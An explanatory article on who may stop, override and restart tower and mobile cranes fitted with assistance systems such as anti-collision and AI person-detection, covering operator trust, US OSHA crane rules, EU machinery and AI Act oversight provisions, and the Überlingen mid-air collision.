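# Who decides to stop: abort authority and operator trust in AI-assisted heavy machinery

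## What an abort decision is, and what takes part in it

An abort decision is the decision to stop, refuse or reverse a planned or ongoing machine movement. On a construction site, the crane operator makes most of these decisions, by letting go of a lever, lowering a load back to the ground, or declining to lift it. Operators of excavators, mine trucks and port machines make similar decisions, but more often about a person or vehicle near the machine than about a load in the air. Crane operators rarely decide alone. A *signal person* directs them by hand signal or radio, a *rigger* attaches the load and checks the slings, and a *lift supervisor* is responsible for the plan. The construction crane rules from OSHA, the US federal workplace safety regulator, reflect this division of responsibility. *29 CFR Part 1926 Subpart CC* (2026) has separate sections on safety devices, operational aids,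 the authority to stop, signals, and keeping clear of the load.

Manufacturers have added equipment that takes part in abort decisions alongside people. An *assistance system*, or aid, is any device that senses the machine or its surroundings and informs, warns or intervenes while a person operates the machine. A *warning system* alerts the operator and leaves the controls to them, while an *intervening system* slows or stops the machine. Any machine with such a device raises the questions of which part of the abort decision the device should take over and whether operators rely on it as much as its performance justifies.

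### One lift, from rigging check to landing

Suppose a tower crane has to move a concrete panel from a lorry to the far side of a half-built block. The panel weighs 3.2 tonnes with its lifting gear. The lorry is 20 metres from the crane's mast, and the landing place is 45 metres from the mast, behind the stair core, where the operator cannot see it.

Before the lift, the rigger picks the slings, attaches them and looks for damage and loose parts. The operator, in a cab high on the mast, sees little of this and has to rely on the rigger's word, but can judge the wind and check the panel's weight against the load chart, the manufacturer's table of how much the crane may lift at each distance. OSHA's *§ 1926.1417* (2012) requires a weight obtained in advance to come from an industry-recognised source, such as the load's manufacturer, or from a recognised calculation, and to reach the operator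 before the lift. Refusing the lift at this point only causes delay. Under US law, an operator with a safety concern may refuse loads until a qualified person has determined that safety is assured (OSHA, *Summary and Explanation of the Rule, Subpart CC*, 2010).

The operator then raises the panel a few inches. The load reading now gives a measured weight, and the rigger can see whether the panel tilts or a sling slips. The operator can reverse the lift by lowering the panel the same few inches. The reading can mislead, though, because a crane's capacity falls as the load moves outward. If the crane is rated for 9 tonnes at 20 metres and 4 tonnes at 45, a panel that uses 36 percent of capacity beside the lorry uses 80 percent at the landing place. If the operator relies on the crane's own instruments for the weight, and the load exceeds 75 percent of capacity at the longest radius of the lift,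 OSHA requires the operator to verify the weight from a recognised source before the lift proceeds. For loads at or above 90 percent of the maximum line pull, the operator must also test the brakes while the load is a few inches up.

Next the operator hoists the panel clear of obstacles, swings the jib round (*slewing*) and runs the trolley, the carriage from which the hook hangs, out along the jib. The operator can still see the panel, but also has to watch the neighbouring crane, the edge of the building, people below and any change in the wind. In *Digital Technologies for Enhancing Crane Safety in Construction*, a review of 94 papers, Zhang and Chen (2023) warn that checking each of these by eye can put a heavy mental workload on the operator. Other people can help by giving a stop signal, which OSHA (2011) requires the operator to obey no matter who gives it.

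If the jib stops abruptly during slewing, the panel keeps moving and swings like a pendulum. A panel travelling at 2 metres per second on 30 metres of rope swings on for about 3.5 metres (the speed times the square root of rope length over gravity, 2 × √(30/9.81)). A full swing there and back takes about 11 seconds. An experienced operator brakes gradually or follows the load with the trolley and jib to damp the swing. Reversing is also harder at this stage, because the ground crew may have reopened the path behind the panel.

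Behind the stair core, the movement becomes a *blind lift*, in which the operator cannot see the load, its path or its landing place for some or all of the movement. The operator still has the instruments in the cab, but knows where the panel is only from the signal person's words and, on some cranes, a camera picture. The signal person can see the danger but cannot work the controls, so every stop includes the time it takes to speak, hear and react. Silence on the radio is a reason to stop, because the operator cannot tell a dead radio from an uneventful descent. Yuen, Yi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 509 construction workers for *Critical Risk Factors for Mobile Crane Safety in Hong Kong* and found that communication during the lift was among the three most critical factors, along with the operator's safety awareness and the main contractor's safety management.

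In the last metre, workers come close to guide the panel by hand or with a tag line, a rope that keeps a load from turning. Stopping at this point leaves the panel hanging beside them, and hoisting it again can trap a hand or pull over a prop that someone has just fixed. The operator sees the load reading fall as the panel touches down and waits for the rigger or signal person to confirm that it is stable. Once the rigger removes the slings, the crew must rig the panel again to reverse the lift.

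### What each aid senses and does

The simplest aids measure only the crane. Zhang and Chen describe a height limit that stops the hoist drum when the hook reaches its maximum height, and a travel limit that stops the trolley at either end of its run. A *load and capacity indicator* measures the weight on the hook and its distance from the mast, and displays the load as a share of what the load chart allows. On a mobile crane, the calculation also needs the boom's angle and length. The training provider OSHAcademy lists indicators for both among the aids in the US rules. A *capacity limiter* takes the same measurements and stops the hoist when the load, or its overturning moment (weight times distance), exceeds the maximum.

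An *anti-collision system* keeps a crane from striking another crane or entering a forbidden zone by warning the operator, or by slowing or stopping the crane. Sensors measure the jib's angle, the trolley's position and often the hook's height. A computer compares these measurements with the positions of neighbouring cranes, received over a data link, and with forbidden zones that someone on site has entered. The sensors do not detect surrounding objects, so the system does not respond to a new scaffold until someone enters it as a zone.

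Cameras on the hook or trolley show the load from above on a screen in the cab. Marriott's *Operator assistance devices*, a trade article that relies on makers' own accounts, describes one such system from the crane maker Moritsch, with a 15-inch display and two-way audio. The picture helps only while the view is clear, and Zhang and Chen point out that panels and walls can block it.

A *proximity detection system*, common in mines, detects people near a machine and warns, slows or disables it. Many versions depend on radio tags. In a 2010 design that Zhang and Chen describe, workers and a mobile crane carried tags that periodically sent an identification signal, and a reader reported unauthorised access when it picked up the signal in a high-risk area. Such a system responds only to tags, so a delivery driver without one can stand under the load without triggering it.

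*AI person-detection* needs no tags. A model trained on many labelled pictures marks the parts of a camera image that probably show a person. It gives each candidate a score, and the system reports a person only if the score is above a threshold the supplier sets. Somebody half hidden behind a pallet may score too low to be reported. Cranes Today's *Vision Technology* (2026) includes AI detection and hook cameras in the latest vision equipment for cranes.

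### Four jobs an aid can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers designers a basis for deciding which functions to automate, and to what extent. It distinguishes four functions: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each one fully, partly or not at all. The aids on a crane fall under these functions as follows.

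| Aid | Gathers information | Interprets it | Chooses an action | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook or trolley camera | Aid | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Load and capacity indicator | Aid | Aid | Operator | Operator |
| Anti-collision, proximity or AI person-detection system that only warns | Aid | Aid | Operator | Operator |
| The same systems when they slow or stop the machine | Aid | Aid | Aid | Aid |
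| Capacity limiter | Aid | Aid | Aid | Aid |

Aids that use the same sensor can belong in different places in the table. A tag reader, for example, can sound a buzzer or trip an emergency stop, depending on how the manufacturer connects it. The boundary between interpreting and choosing is also sometimes unclear. A buzzer only warns of a danger, while a display that reads "stop slewing" also suggests a response.

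In the bottom two rows an engineer has chosen the action in advance, and it is nearly always to slow or stop. People still decide whether to refuse a lift before it starts or reverse one that has gone wrong. Some makers also leave the decision to stop to people. In Marriott's article, Brian Elkins of the crane maker Link-Belt says his firm's wind indicators only inform the operator because a gust can make the reading spike, and the firm does not want the operator to be suddenly unable to control the load. This is a maker's reasoning and he cites no trial, but the pendulum problem gives it some support.

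The scheme describes devices better than it describes people. Replying to another researcher's comments on such models, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that predictions differ from real-life observations. The table can show who does which job on a crane, but it cannot be used to predict how well the operator and the aid will work together.

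### Trust, and what operators do with it

*Trust* is the operator's expectation that the system will do its job when it matters. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude that people hold when they are uncertain and vulnerable, and distinguish it from behaviour. Trust influences what people do but does not determine it, because workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect behaviour. An operator who expects the anti-collision system to stop the jib before it reaches the next crane's ropes trusts the system, even in a week when the two jibs never come near each other.

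*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two forms of the behaviour. *Compliance* means acting when the system warns, for example when the capacity alarm sounds as the trolley runs out and the operator stops the trolley and brings it back in. *Reliance* means carrying on without further checks when the system is silent, as when the operator slews through the area that two cranes share without looking across at the other jib, because no alarm has sounded. An operator can show one without the other, for example by obeying every capacity alarm but still looking across each time. With an intervening system, little compliance is left to observe, because the machine stops regardless of what the operator thinks of the warning, but reliance matters as much as before.

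*Calibration* is the match between how far operators depend on a system and how dependable it is in the conditions at hand. A well-calibrated operator might depend on AI person-detection at noon but ask the signal person for an extra check at dusk, when the camera picture is poor. Lee and See define calibration as the match between trust, which is an attitude, and the automation's capabilities. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust and trust that falls short of them distrust. In a cab, dependence is easier to check than trust because an observer can see it. Lee and See also define *resolution* as how closely trust follows changes in capability, so an operator who treats noon and dusk alike shows little of it. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to a particular function, as when an operator depends on the load reading but doubts the person-detection.

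*Over-reliance* is depending on a system more than its performance justifies. For example, an operator over-relies on the proximity alarm if they lower the panel behind the stair core because the alarm is silent, on a site where visitors carry no tags.

Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper gave the field its usual terms for how people use automation well or badly: use, misuse, disuse and abuse. *Use* means the operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. In a case Lee and See describe, the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Disuse* means neglecting automation that could help, as when a crane operator stops attending to a warning buzzer. False alarms commonly cause disuse,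 and they often happen because whoever set the alarm did not consider how rare the danger is.

*Abuse* occurs when designers automate a function, or managers install the automation, without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes whatever the device leaves over. For example, a contractor might buy hook cameras and take the signal person off blind lifts without asking whether one operator can follow a screen, a load reading and a neighbouring jib at once. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. An operator who ignores a buzzer may therefore be reacting to a manager's or designer's decision.

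### Kinds of evidence

Site comparisons compare machines with an aid to machines without it, or the same machines before and after the aid is added. They come closest to showing whether an aid changes what happens in real work, but they require a working device on an active site, and research has seldom got that far. Of the 94 papers that Zhang and Chen reviewed, fifteen (16.0 percent) tested a prototype on an actual project, and such a test need not include a comparison. Deaths are too rare to be a useful measure on a few sites (Yuen and colleagues cite 18 crane-related deaths in all of Hong Kong between 2015 and 2022), so researchers have to count near misses, alarms or stops instead, and those counts vary with how diligently each site records them.

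Small experiments can isolate a cause because they control the conditions. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee (2007) randomly assigned 64 drivers to four groups of 16 in a driving simulator. One group had accurate collision warnings, one had none, and two had systems in which only 29 percent of the alarms marked a critical event. Random assignment allowed the researchers to attribute differences between the groups to the alarms. But the participants were car drivers, and the alarms were unusually frequent. Those with the imperfect systems received 17 alarms during the experiment, whereas a road test with 66 drivers over 49,000 miles recorded about one warning per 100 miles. An operator who has worked with an alarm for months may respond differently.

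Worker surveys record the beliefs of many people who know the work. Yuen and colleagues asked about 33 risk factors. Safety practitioners were the largest group of respondents, at 32 percent, and 57 percent of all respondents had been involved in lifting operations. The ranking shows where people in the Hong Kong industry see danger, but it does not measure how often poor communication causes an accident or whether a camera would prevent one.

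Accident reports can show how a particular decision went wrong, and sometimes reveal a failure that no designer had thought of. They leave out the lifts that someone stopped in time, so they cannot give the rate at which operators or aids fail. Yuen and colleagues also note that analysts who rely on past accidents are limited in what they can predict about new hazards, which matters for equipment as recent as AI person-detection. Percentages quoted without their source reports deserve little weight. For example, a picture caption in Cranes Today's article, beside the name of the camera product HookCam, attributes 80 percent of crane accidents to poor visibility and miscommunication but cites no count.

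## Deciding who may stop, override and restart the machine

A site has to assign three powers over a machine's movement, and it can give each to different people or devices. *Stopping* means halting a movement or refusing to begin it. *Overriding* means using a control the designer provided to continue despite a warning or an automatic stop, while the system still detects the danger. *Restarting* means moving again after somebody has found that the reason for the stop is gone.

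Mistakes in stopping, overriding and restarting a machine differ in how much harm they can do. An operator who stops needlessly while the panel hangs a few inches above the lorry loses a minute. An operator who overrides the anti-collision system on a wrong guess may remove the last thing that keeps the hoist rope off the neighbouring jib. A wrong restart is dangerous because the ground crew may have walked under the stopped load, expecting it to stay still. A site that gives all three powers to whoever holds the levers treats these mistakes as equally serious.

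### US crane rules

Anyone on a US construction site may stop a crane, and a person who notices something unsafe has a duty to signal a stop to the operator or the signal person (§ 1926.1419(j)). The operator must obey a stop signal "irrespective of who gives it" (§ 1926.1417(y), 2012 printed edition). OSHA's web version, *Operation*, instead has the text of § 1926.1419(j) under paragraph (y), with a note that cites (y) for the duty to obey, so a reader who checks only the web page can miss where the duty comes from.

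The power to direct a crane is much narrower than the power to stop it. Only one person at a time may signal the crane, except to stop it, so a labourer who may not direct the movement of a panel may still halt it. OSHA's duty to obey a stop signal covers only signals from people, not buzzers. Paragraph (k) of § 1926.1417 forbids using safety devices and operational aids as a substitute for the operator's professional judgement. Operators therefore may not treat a silent alarm as permission to proceed, but the rule is a poor reason to dismiss an alarm that is sounding.

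Section 1926.1418 also lets the operator refuse loads until a qualified person finds the lift safe. A *qualified person* is someone who has shown, through a degree, a certificate, professional standing or long experience, that they can solve the relevant kind of problem. One commenter on the draft rule argued that OSHA had no authority to require this, and another feared that operators would abuse the power. Both asked OSHA to limit it to possible breaches of the crane rules. OSHA refused, in a 2010 explanation reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2026). It reasoned that no rule can anticipate every hazard, and that an operator who is unsure whether a concern falls under a particular paragraph may hesitate when they need to stop. The operator needs only a good-faith belief that safety may be at risk.

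The qualified person can then find either that there was no hazard or that corrective action has removed it. Either finding ends the operator's authority to refuse, even if the operator disagrees, but a new concern restores it. Industry standards had called only for the operator to raise the concern with a supervisor before proceeding.

Section 1926.1418 supplies only one of several restart conditions in the US rules. The condition depends on why the crane stopped.

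| Reason for the stop | What must happen before the crane moves again |
|---|---|
| Operator has a safety concern (§ 1926.1418) | A qualified person determines that safety is assured |
| Operator sees a problem and needs to talk to the signal person (§ 1926.1419(g)) | The two agree that the problem is resolved |
| Signal contact is lost (§ 1926.1419(f)) | Contact returns, and the operator receives and understands a proper signal |
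| A worker has gone out of the operator's sight into the area the crane's body sweeps (§ 1926.1424(a)(3)) | Word reaches the operator, by a method agreed beforehand, that the worker is safe |
| Load reading exceeds 75 percent of capacity at the longest radius, with no independent weight (§ 1926.1417(o)) | The operator verifies the weight from a recognised source |
| A safety device fails (§ 1926.1415) | The device works again |
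| An operational aid fails (§ 1926.1416) | The device works again, or the employer puts a specified temporary measure in place |

The 75 percent row comes closest to making the decision depend on a device. At the landing place in the earlier example the threshold is 3 tonnes (75 percent of 4), so the 3.2-tonne panel has to wait unless there is an independent figure for its weight. Nobody may override the rated capacity behind this check. An operator must not exceed it, and an employer must not require an operator to do so. *Cranes and Derricks in Construction*, a plain-language OSHA guide, explains that the manufacturer's safety factor allows for swinging loads, wind and other variable conditions. It is not spare capacity, although some crane users believe it lets them exceed the load chart.

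### When the equipment fails

The last two rows of the table depend on the distinction between safety devices and operational aids, which can surprise people who know the equipment. The safety devices in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) are mostly simple items, such as boom stops, pedal-brake locks, a level indicator and a horn. If one fails, the operator must stop safely and the employer must take the crane out of service; no substitute is allowed. Operational aids include most of the sensors and limiters, such as the anti-two-blocking device, which keeps the hook block from striking the boom tip, and devices that weigh the load or limit its overturning moment. If one of these fails, the operator stops until the employer has put a substitute in place, such as a mark on the rope or a spotter. According to the full text in J. J. Keller's *Operational aids* (2023), the crane may then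 work for up to 7 days with some aids out of order and 30 days with others, or longer if the parts are on order.

A mobile crane without a working horn therefore must not lift, but one without a working load indicator may. This ranking makes more sense if it reflects whether people can temporarily do a device's job another way, rather than how much harm the device prevents. The rigger can get the panel's weight from its maker, and a spotter can watch the rope. The horn does not fit this explanation well.

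Tower cranes have their own lists of safety devices and operational aids, which J. J. Keller's *Tower cranes* (2023) reprints. The safety devices include an emergency stop switch at the operator's station, brakes that set themselves if power fails, and levers that return to neutral or stop the movement when the operator lets go. The load moment limiter is an operational aid with a 7-day repair limit. Anti-collision systems are on neither list, so these lists do not require the site to stop work if one fails. The site has to rely instead on a more general duty in OSHA's *Work area control* (2010), which requires the controlling entity, usually the main contractor, to set up a system for coordinating cranes when any part of one is within the working radius of another. OSHA leaves the details open, including who may enter the shared space first and what happens when the data link drops.

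### European rules

European law puts most of these duties on the manufacturer. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, so a crane that a manufacturer sells today still falls under the Directive. Both contain much the same rules on stopping. A machine's stop control must take priority over its start controls. An emergency stop must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. The manufacturer must also design the controls so that releasing the emergency stop only permits a restart, which normally takes a separate, deliberate action by a person.

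The Regulation also requires lifting machines above a working load of 1,000 kilograms or an overturning moment of 40,000 newton-metres to warn the driver of an overload and prevent dangerous movement. Where several fixed or rail-mounted lifting machines can move in the same space, the manufacturer must make it possible to fit a system that avoids collisions, but the site still has to decide whether to fit one. For control systems whose behaviour can evolve, it must be possible to correct the machine at all times, and data on safety-related decisions must remain available to the authorities for a year.

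Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which has the most detailed rules on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on a system's output. The Act requires these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so a designer could argue that a supervisor, not the person in the cab, should have the power to override an automatic stop.

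The stop button in Article 14 stops the AI system, not necessarily the crane. If the AI system is a person-detector that can halt the crane, switching it off might leave the crane free to move with the landing place unmonitored. A safe state for the detector would then have to include a slow or stationary crane.

Article 14 will probably not apply directly to such a detector. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the Machinery Regulation to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that this excludes machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act due by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's high-risk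 duties apply to AI in other regulated products from the same date, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation.

The change came out of a dispute over duplicate regulation. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that the European Parliament argued that product sectors such as machinery were already heavily regulated and that a second layer would add cost. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* opposes the change, calling the period until August 2028 a limbo in which machinery has no equivalent AI-specific regime. It objects that manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. The objection has force for the future, but nobody lost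 a protection already in operation, because the high-risk duties for AI in machinery had not begun to apply when the Omnibus took effect. The general safety requirements for machines also apply throughout.

How a supplier describes its product may matter more. Under the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely to assist users. One supplier might sell person-detection software as protection for ground workers, while another sells nearly the same software as a viewing aid for operators. Whether that distinction carries over to machinery will depend on the delegated act. A buyer can reduce the uncertainty by asking for the intended purpose in writing before giving the system any power to stop a crane.

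### The case for the operator's final word

The operator often knows things that no sensor measures. The operator may notice a new scaffold that nobody has entered as a forbidden zone, a gust that has begun to turn the panel, or a new signal person whose instructions have been slightly late all day. OSHA relied on this kind of knowledge when it defended the operator's power to stop, calling a capable operator "well qualified" to judge whether an operation raises a safety concern.

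Responsibility is another reason to let operators overrule the machine. If a prosecutor, an employer or a colleague's family will ask the operator why the load moved, it seems unfair to leave the decision to a device the operator could not overrule. However, an article in Social Europe argues that accountability should rest with those who design, make and deploy the system. It describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person, so the driver has to stop it, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Crane operators, too, should not carry the blame for a failure they could not detect. Responsibility is therefore a good reason to give operators information and a way to stop the machine, but a weaker reason to let them cancel an automatic stop.

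Stopping a lift at the wrong moment can set the load swinging or leave it hanging over people. The operator then needs enough control to move the load somewhere safe, even though a device has stopped the lift.

### The case for the machine's final word

Speed is the clearest advantage of automatic stopping. Suppose a crane is moving a panel at 2 metres per second towards a worker behind a stair core. If the signal person takes one second to notice the danger and another to speak, and the operator takes one more second to respond, the panel travels 6 metres before braking begins. If a system reacts in 0.3 seconds, the panel travels 0.6 metres. These reaction times are assumptions, and the braking distance is the same in both cases, but skill cannot remove the difference when one person sees the danger and another controls the crane.

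A device also does not tire, so it checks the neighbouring jib as often in the tenth hour as in the first, while the operator divides attention between a load reading, a radio and the wind. But devices work less well when dust covers a lens, an angle sensor drifts, or a worker forgets to charge a tag.

Production pressure may be the best argument for automatic limits, because a capacity limiter keeps to its threshold even when the concrete is setting and the site manager is on the radio. The committee that negotiated the US crane rules identified pressure from some employers to proceed with unsafe lifts as a significant problem in the industry. This was the judgement of people who knew the trade rather than a count of incidents, but it explains why OSHA forbade employers from requiring lifts above rated capacity.

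But the pressure moves to whoever sets the thresholds, draws the forbidden zones or holds the override key. A manager who cannot pressure the limiter can have a forbidden zone made smaller before the shift, and the anti-collision system then enforces the new boundary.

The arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different powers. The operator's wider knowledge is a reason to let the operator stop the machine unconditionally and move it enough to make a load safe. The machine reacts quickly and is not affected by deadline pressure, which is a reason to have automatic stops that nobody in the cab can cancel at will. The main dispute is over whether the operator may override those stops. The case for an override depends on the operator having information at that moment that the sensor lacks, and on continued movement being safer than holding still. Both can be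 true, for example if the anti-collision system has the wrong position for a jib that the operator can see is parked elsewhere. But an operator in a hurry can easily believe both when neither is true, so a second person should have to confirm them.

### When a person and a machine give opposite orders: Überlingen

An aviation accident showed what can happen when nobody has settled in advance whose instruction takes priority. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that exchanges data between aircraft and commands one crew to climb and the other to descend. The air traffic controller in Zurich, who was handling the sector alone, noticed the conflict late and instructed the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS commanded that crew to climb and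 the freighter's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the freighter's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

Each crew had grounds to obey the instruction it followed. In their 2004 report, the German accident investigators criticised the international and national rules on TCAS, and the manuals based on them, as inconsistent, incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller also could not see the TCAS commands, so he repeated his own instruction without knowing that it contradicted one of them.

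The International Civil Aviation Organization then made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and that they must never manoeuvre against it. Once a crew reports such a command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. The command thus overrides the controller's instructions only for a short, clearly marked period.

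This does not mean that a crane's automatic system should always outrank people. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the crew had to choose between two movements, and the system had already coordinated its choice with the other aircraft. A crane can usually hold still, so the site can let a stop override an instruction to move, whether the stop comes from a person or a device, without ranking one above the other. The jib then stays still if the anti-collision system has stopped it and the signal person calls for more slewing, and it also stops if the signal person shouts stop when the system has detected nothing.

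The need for everyone to follow the same rule does carry over. The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had ignored it and followed the controller. The same kind of mismatch arises on two cranes with overlapping jibs when one operator treats an anti-collision warning as binding and the other treats it as advice.

### Anyone may stop, only a qualified person may restart

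This compromise is attractive because it makes the cautious action easy and the risky one harder. It works well before a lift and during the first few inches of hoisting. A rigger of any rank who notices a frayed sling can stop the work, but may not know enough to decide whether the sling is fit for use. The rule also gives the decision to resume to someone other than the operator, who feels the delay most directly.

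The rule causes a problem when a load is suspended. A stopped panel hanging over an access road is still a hazard, and OSHA generally forbids the operator to leave the controls while a load is suspended. If the qualified person is twenty minutes away and the wind is rising, the rule, read literally, leaves the panel hanging there. The rule therefore needs a separate permission to *make safe*, which lets the operator lower the load or take it back the way it came once the signal person confirms that the path is clear. This would not count as a restart.

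Calling a qualified person before every restart is impractical when stops are frequent. Suppose an anti-collision system stops a crane thirty times in a shift because the jibs share a busy corner, and each call takes five minutes. The site would lose two and a half hours a day, and somebody would soon start approving restarts by radio without looking, or bypass the system. The US rules avoid this problem by requiring a qualified person only when the operator refuses under § 1926.1418. Under § 1926.1419(g), the operator and signal person can settle a problem between themselves.

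Qualification is also specific to a subject. An experienced rigger can judge a sling, but may have no idea why a camera system reported a person beside an empty pallet. Restarting after an automatic stop may only require someone who can stand at the landing place and look. The qualified person can come under the same pressure as the operator. A commenter raised this concern during the US rulemaking, and OSHA replied that it knew of no further measure it could add to the standard to prevent such pressure.

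A better rule would still let anyone or anything stop the machine, but would require the person who restarts it to be able to check that the particular reason for the stop has gone. The system must therefore show why it stopped. An operator who sees only a red light cannot know whether to call the other crane, the signal person or a technician.

### An authority table for two tower cranes

In the panel lift example, crane A carries the panel to the blind landing place behind the stair core. Crane B stands nearby with a lower jib, and the two jibs overlap above the lorry road. US rules let A's jib pass over B's if neither crane can touch the other's structure, but A's hoist rope and load hang low enough to hit B's jib. A manual excerpted by OSHAcademy extends the ban on contact to the load. A photo caption in *Three Tower Cranes* (2015), from the online construction safety library eLCOSH,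 lists swing restrictions, ground markings for allowable crane travel, and training for signal persons as the preparation such sites need.

Both cranes have anti-collision systems that slow and then stop the slewing. Crane A also has a camera at the landing place that uses AI to detect people and warn the operator. A signal person stands where they can see the landing. The main contractor has appointed a lift supervisor who has the knowledge to act as the qualified person for rigging, loads and crane movements.

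| Event | Who or what stops | Override | Who restarts, and on what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A doubts the rigging or the wind | Operator A | Nobody, including the site manager | Operator A, after the supervisor has examined the cause and found the lift safe |
| Capacity limiter trips as the trolley runs out | Limiter | Nobody; operator A may bring the load inward or lower it | Operator A, after the supervisor has established why the load was too heavy for the radius |
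| Anti-collision system stops A's slewing towards B | System | Supervisor only, if both operators confirm by eye or radio that the system has B's position wrong | Operator A, once operator B confirms that the jib is clear and the system has released the movement |
| Data link between the cranes fails | Both operators stay out of the overlap | Nobody | Supervisor, who admits one crane at a time with a spotter watching the other jib |
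| Radio goes silent during the blind descent | Operator A | Nobody | Operator A, after the signal person gives a proper signal that A understands |
| AI system reports a person at the landing; signal person sees none | Operator A holds the load | Nobody | Operator A, after the signal person has checked the spot marked on the screen |
| Any worker signals stop | Operator of the crane named; both operators if no crane is named | Nobody | Operator and signal person, after asking the worker what they saw |

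US rules are the source of much of the first and fifth rows and of the duty to stop in the last. Each site chooses the rest, because OSHA does not list anti-collision systems or AI person-detection among required equipment for tower cranes. The only override in the table belongs to someone outside both cabs and applies when the operators can show that the system is wrong. A site might reasonably drop this override and wait for a technician instead.

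Suppose operator A is slewing the panel towards the landing when operator B swings crane B's jib over the lorry road. The anti-collision system slows and then stops crane A. The signal person, whose view of crane B is blocked by the stair core, calls for A to keep coming. Under the rules in the table, a stop takes priority over an instruction to move, so operator A holds and tells the signal person why. Operator B brings the jib back and confirms on the radio that it is clear. If B cannot move, A may take the panel back to the lorry as a make-safe movement, provided somebody on the ground has checked the path behind it.

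The radio plan has to match the table. OSHA allows several cranes to share a dedicated channel, and normally requires the signal person to identify the crane before each instruction. A frightened labourer who shouts "stop" will not do that, so the last row stops both cranes if nobody names one. This will occasionally stop a crane needlessly. If crane B has a load above people at that moment, its operator may need to make the load safe before holding still, and both operators should agree on that before the shift.

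## Choosing between a warning, a slow-down and an automatic stop

Under the authority table, an anti-collision system may stop crane A, but an engineer still has to set the distance at which it acts and choose whether it first warns the operator or slows the jib. These choices depend mostly on speed, delay and braking, and on a crane they also depend on how the load moves after the jib has stopped.

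### How an anti-collision system works

According to an overview in Cranes Today from about 2007, an anti-collision system measures the jib's angle with a cog that sits in the teeth of the slewing ring. A luffing crane, whose jib tilts up and down, has an angle sensor at the foot of the jib. The computer tracks the crane's speed and compares its position with neighbouring cranes and forbidden zones. The principle seems to have changed little since. Schock-Schmidtke, Bernabé Caparrós and Fottner (2025), in *3D Vision Based Anti-Collision System for Automatic Load Movements with Tower Cranes*, describe the same basic arrangement across current makers, with a warning first and a stop in an emergency.

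The computer also needs data on how quickly the crane can stop, because a long jib has a great deal of inertia. In a separate article for Cranes Today, a designer of such systems explains that the installer records the crane's braking capacity in the computer during set-up. The computer then continuously calculates whether each moving part can still stop before it hits another. EN 17076, the European standard for these systems, which CEN amended in 2025, covers much the same inputs, including the crane's position, its response time and manually entered information.

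That manual information includes fixed obstacles. With most makers' systems, a technician moves the hook to the edge of a forbidden area and saves its position, which takes about a minute per point. One maker, e-Build, offered to load the points from site drawings instead and claimed that this saved days of set-up. The director of a rival firm, SMIE, objected that drawings are not accurate to the centimetre.

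*Tower Crane Anti-collision and Zoning Systems* (2021), a British guidance note from the Construction Plant-hire Association, defines two zones that the technician sets around each obstacle. The *buffer zone* lies next to the obstacle or the other crane. The *approach zone* lies outside it and gives the crane room to slow down. When the crane enters the approach zone, the system cuts the movement to low speed. At the buffer zone, the system stops movement towards the obstacle, and the operator can then move the crane only away from the obstacle or parallel to it, at low speed. When two cranes approach each other, the system slows both. On some models, the approach zone starts further out when the crane is moving faster.

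The slow-down matters more than the final stop, as the earlier concrete panel example shows. Suppose crane A's trolley, with the panel below it, is moving towards crane B at 2 metres per second, the slewing brake slows it by 0.3 metres per second every second, and the system takes 0.3 seconds to react. If the system braked only when the trolley reached the buffer zone, the trolley would run about 7.3 metres into it. If the system instead starts slowing the trolley in a 10-metre approach zone before the buffer, the trolley reaches 0.5 metres per second after about 6.9 metres, creeps for another 6 seconds, and runs only 0.6 metres into the buffer zone. The operator can use those 6 seconds to look for the other jib and talk to its operator.

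The buffer zone has to cover everything the sensors do not measure, including the size of the load and the bending of the mast. The system treats the load as infinitely tall, so it will not let the operator lift over another crane. If the panel is wider than the technician allowed for, its edge can cross the boundary while the hook is still outside. The slinger or signal person has to prevent that with tag lines. The British code of practice for tower cranes, BS 7121-5, therefore treats these systems as a secondary aid to planning and communication.

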